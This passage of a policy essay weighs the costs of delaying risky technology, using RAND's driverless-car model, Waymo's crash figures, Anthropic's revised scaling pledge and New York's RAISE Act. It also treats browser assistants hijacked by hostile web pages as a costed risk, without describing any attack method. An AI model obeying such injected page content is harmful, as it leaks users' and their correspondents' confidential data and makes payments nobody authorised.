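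The 10% rule saved more lives in nearly all conditions over 15 years and in every combination of conditions over 30 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The difference was thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In some scenarios, waiting for near-perfect cars led to more than half a million additional deaths.

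About 35,000 people a year were dying on American roads when RAND modeled the release of driverless cars. If driverless cars did a fifth of the driving, which would otherwise account for 7,000 of those deaths, and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would save 700 lives a year. Waiting ten years to release them would therefore mean 7,000 more deaths, even if the cars never improved. If driving on real roads also helps manufacturers improve the cars, as RAND assumed, early release would save far more lives in later years.

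The result therefore depends on early release not slowing that improvement. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a San Francisco pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up the business. If crashes by mediocre early cars provoked a general ban, early release could lose more lives than it saves. In the example above, cars that are 90% safer would save 6,300 lives a year, so banning them for two years would lead to 12,600 more deaths, which exceeds the number of lives early release had saved in ten years.

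It is also hard to know before release that a car is 10% safer. In the United States, roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven. A company's cars would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death for it to be 95% confident that they were no deadlier than human-driven cars, and many more to show a 10% improvement. No test fleet can practically drive that far, so companies must rely on injuries and lesser crashes, which are more frequent.

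### Waymo's record

Waymo runs driverless taxis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, compares the taxis' crash rates over 56.7 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers, drawn from police-reported crashes and state mileage records.

eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the paper's main result as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Human Progress reports large reductions in several kinds of crash:

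| Kind of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| At intersections, with injuries | 96% |
| Involving pedestrians | 92% |
| Involving cyclists | 82% |
| Involving motorcyclists | 82% |

Waymo has an obvious interest in such figures, but outsiders have reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an institute funded by American insurers, describes an analysis of about 50 million driverless miles that counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police.

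Waymo's newer figures are not peer-reviewed. EVwire reports that by March 2026 the taxis had driven more than 220 million miles and had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. That is 45 fewer, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 48. The company also claims 707 fewer crashes with injuries of any kind. If that is roughly right, keeping the taxis off the road until 2026 would have led to about 700 more such crashes.

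Waymo's safety record doesn't confirm RAND's case for releasing cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers, because Waymo's cars are much safer than that. Measured by serious injuries, they are already at least 75% safer, and at least 90% safer according to the company's latest figures. Waymo also expanded in stages, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. Its success therefore supports careful staged release more than an early general launch.

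### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

RAND's comparison counts every death equally, whoever causes it. But a company that releases a driverless car is responsible for the crashes its software causes, whereas other drivers cause the deaths that occur while it waits. Many philosophers, including Philippa Foot in a 1967 paper, have held that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them.

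Let w be the number of deaths a company must prevent to justify causing one, and r the share by which its cars are safer than human drivers. For every death that human drivers would have caused, the cars cause 1 − r. Release is then justified only if w × (1 − r) is at most 1, which means

r ≥ 1 − 1/w

If all deaths count equally, any improvement in safety is enough to justify release. Someone who thinks causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one should wait until the cars are 50% safer. Someone who thinks it is four times as bad should wait for RAND's 75% standard, and someone who thinks it is ten times as bad should wait for its 90% standard. So a person can accept everything in RAND's model and still consistently prefer to wait.

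A high weight is hard to defend for cars, though. Foot's cases include killing one person to make a serum from his body that would save several others, which sacrifices him for their benefit. Nobody is sacrificed in this way if driverless cars make everyone safer. A pedestrian who doesn't know which vehicle might hit her has good reason to want the safer ones on her street, even though a few people will die who would have survived with human drivers. It would be different if the cars protected their passengers at the expense of cyclists, so Waymo's figures for pedestrians and cyclists matter more to the moral argument than its overall average.

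### What it costs to delay a browser assistant

Driverless cars can reduce an existing danger because they replace human drivers, who already kill people. A browser assistant mostly replaces a person typing, so releasing it adds a new danger, that the assistant will be hijacked, unless the company has evidence that it reduces existing ones. People do fall for fraudulent emails, and a company could in principle show that its assistant is fooled less often than its users and reduces their total losses, but it would need to measure this, as Waymo measured crashes.

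A decision to delay release should also account for the benefits users would lose. In the Hand formula example, 10,000 hijackings a year cost a million users $3 million. If the assistant is worth $5 a year to each user, a six-month delay would prevent $1.5 million in losses but deprive users of $2.5 million worth of convenience. On money alone, the company should release now and improve the assistant later.

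The calculation changes if, as before, one hijacking in ten also exposes a confidential letter. A six-month delay would then prevent 500 leaks, and would be worthwhile if preventing each leak is worth more than $2,000. The second half of premise (4) matters here because users get the convenience, while the people who write to them bear most of the exposure. One can reasonably deny that a million small savings of time together justify exposing somebody's medical history. Unlike the pedestrian on a street with safer cars, that person takes on more risk and gets nothing in return.

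The company can also release an assistant that compares prices and summarises public pages now, and hold back access to the mailbox. This is better than releasing everything now or nothing for six months, because users get part of the $5 at once and no letters leak. The case against delay is much stronger for a product that can't be released in parts and prevents serious harm, such as a system that finds cancers doctors miss.

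### When rivals will release anyway

Even if all four premises are true, a company may object that waiting is pointless because its customers will buy a rival's product. This objection sometimes has merit. Suppose the rival's assistant obeys 5 hostile pages in 100. If the company releases its own assistant now, its million users suffer 10,000 hijackings a year. If it waits and 300,000 of them switch to the rival, they suffer 15,000. Waiting leads to more hijackings if more than a fifth of the users switch.

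The risk of losing users to a more dangerous rival excuses an early release only if the company knows that its product is safer and can show that many users would switch. Companies tend to believe their own products are safer, so that belief alone is not enough. Even when both conditions are met, the argument supports releasing the safest version that would keep those users, so it doesn't excuse leaving out a limit on payments that few of them would mind. If the two products are equally dangerous, the company can say only that somebody else would have done the same harm, which doesn't excuse doing it.

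The argument does show why companies need common rules. Two firms might both prefer that each spend six months on safety, but either would lose customers by waiting alone, so both launch. A rule that binds both removes that reason to hurry. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI made this point on 30 November 2026. The company said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position. It wants shared standards so that cautious developers are not at a disadvantage.

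### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and doesn't cover hijacked browsers. But its history is the best-documented case of a company changing a promise to wait because of its competitors. From September 2023 the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that doesn't contain the promise.

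Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, it cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Semafor reports that an executive put the competitive reason more bluntly, telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

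Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". It still commits to delay if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk. It would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. But it makes no firm promise to delay when careless rivals are level with it or ahead, which is when such a promise would require the greatest sacrifice.

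Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, worry in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also note that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic should by its own logic campaign harder for regulation. Harsher critics believe that Anthropic broke its word. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now regard AI companies' safety commitments as worthless.

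The old pledge was never quite as firm as many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote, broadened in the second version, that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The pledge also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could force a pause. This resembles the problem of the firm that would rather not test. On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

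That is a fair judgement about candour, but it doesn't establish that competition excuses releasing a dangerous model. The collective-action argument is also much stronger for catastrophes than for hijackings. If a rival's model helped someone start a pandemic, Anthropic's customers would fall ill too, however careful Anthropic had been. But when a browser company limits its assistant's payments, its own users are safer whatever its rivals do, so an argument about pandemics doesn't justify leaving out a confirmation step.

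Events later in the year also suggest that individual companies can tolerate short delays. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough.

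Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it counts against the claim that investors always punish caution. However, these delays lasted weeks, and they don't show whether a company could withstand a two-year wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposes legislation to slow it instead.

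### New York's deleted rule

New York briefly had a law that would have made part of this argument binding on all large developers. The RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it, prohibited them from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the National Law Review. Under such a rule, no developer could cite the others as an excuse.

The final law does not contain the ban on deployment. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that amendments removed it, along with a requirement for annual independent audits. The state senate passed the amending bill by 58 votes to 1, and the governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the AI Law Wiki.

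When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, it will mainly require developers to disclose information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A developer that honestly reported an unreasonable risk and released its model anyway would not break the act by doing so, though it could still be liable for negligence if someone was hurt.

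Disclosure lets customers and legislators react, but two firms may still both launch because neither can wait alone. For browser assistants, the European Union will come closer to solving this problem in December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities starts to apply to every manufacturer that sells there. Ordinary liability also binds all competitors, and Amodei wants to keep it. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that companies should answer for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", even if they have complied with AI legislation.

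### The version that survives

The argument fails to justify a general rule that companies should hold back any system with a known flaw. Premise (3) is false when nobody has a promising repair, and premise (4) is false for products like Waymo's taxis, which prevent far more harm than they cause and make bystanders safer too.

A duty of care can justify a narrower kind of delay, more often for particular capabilities than for a whole product. A developer should withhold a capability that endangers people who can't protect themselves while it has a realistic plan to make that capability safer and nobody suffers serious harm by going without it. If it has no such plan, it should release the product without that capability, or with limits on it that ordinary code can enforce. When most of the danger falls on people who get none of the benefit, their safety should count for more than the users'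 convenience.

The developer has to set a test for ending the delay, because otherwise it can wait indefinitely or release as soon as a rival does. It may sometimes release earlier to keep users away from a more dangerous product, but only with evidence that its own product is safer and that users would switch to it. The browser company can therefore sell its page summariser now, and add payments to approved recipients once hired attackers have tried and failed to make it pay anyone else.
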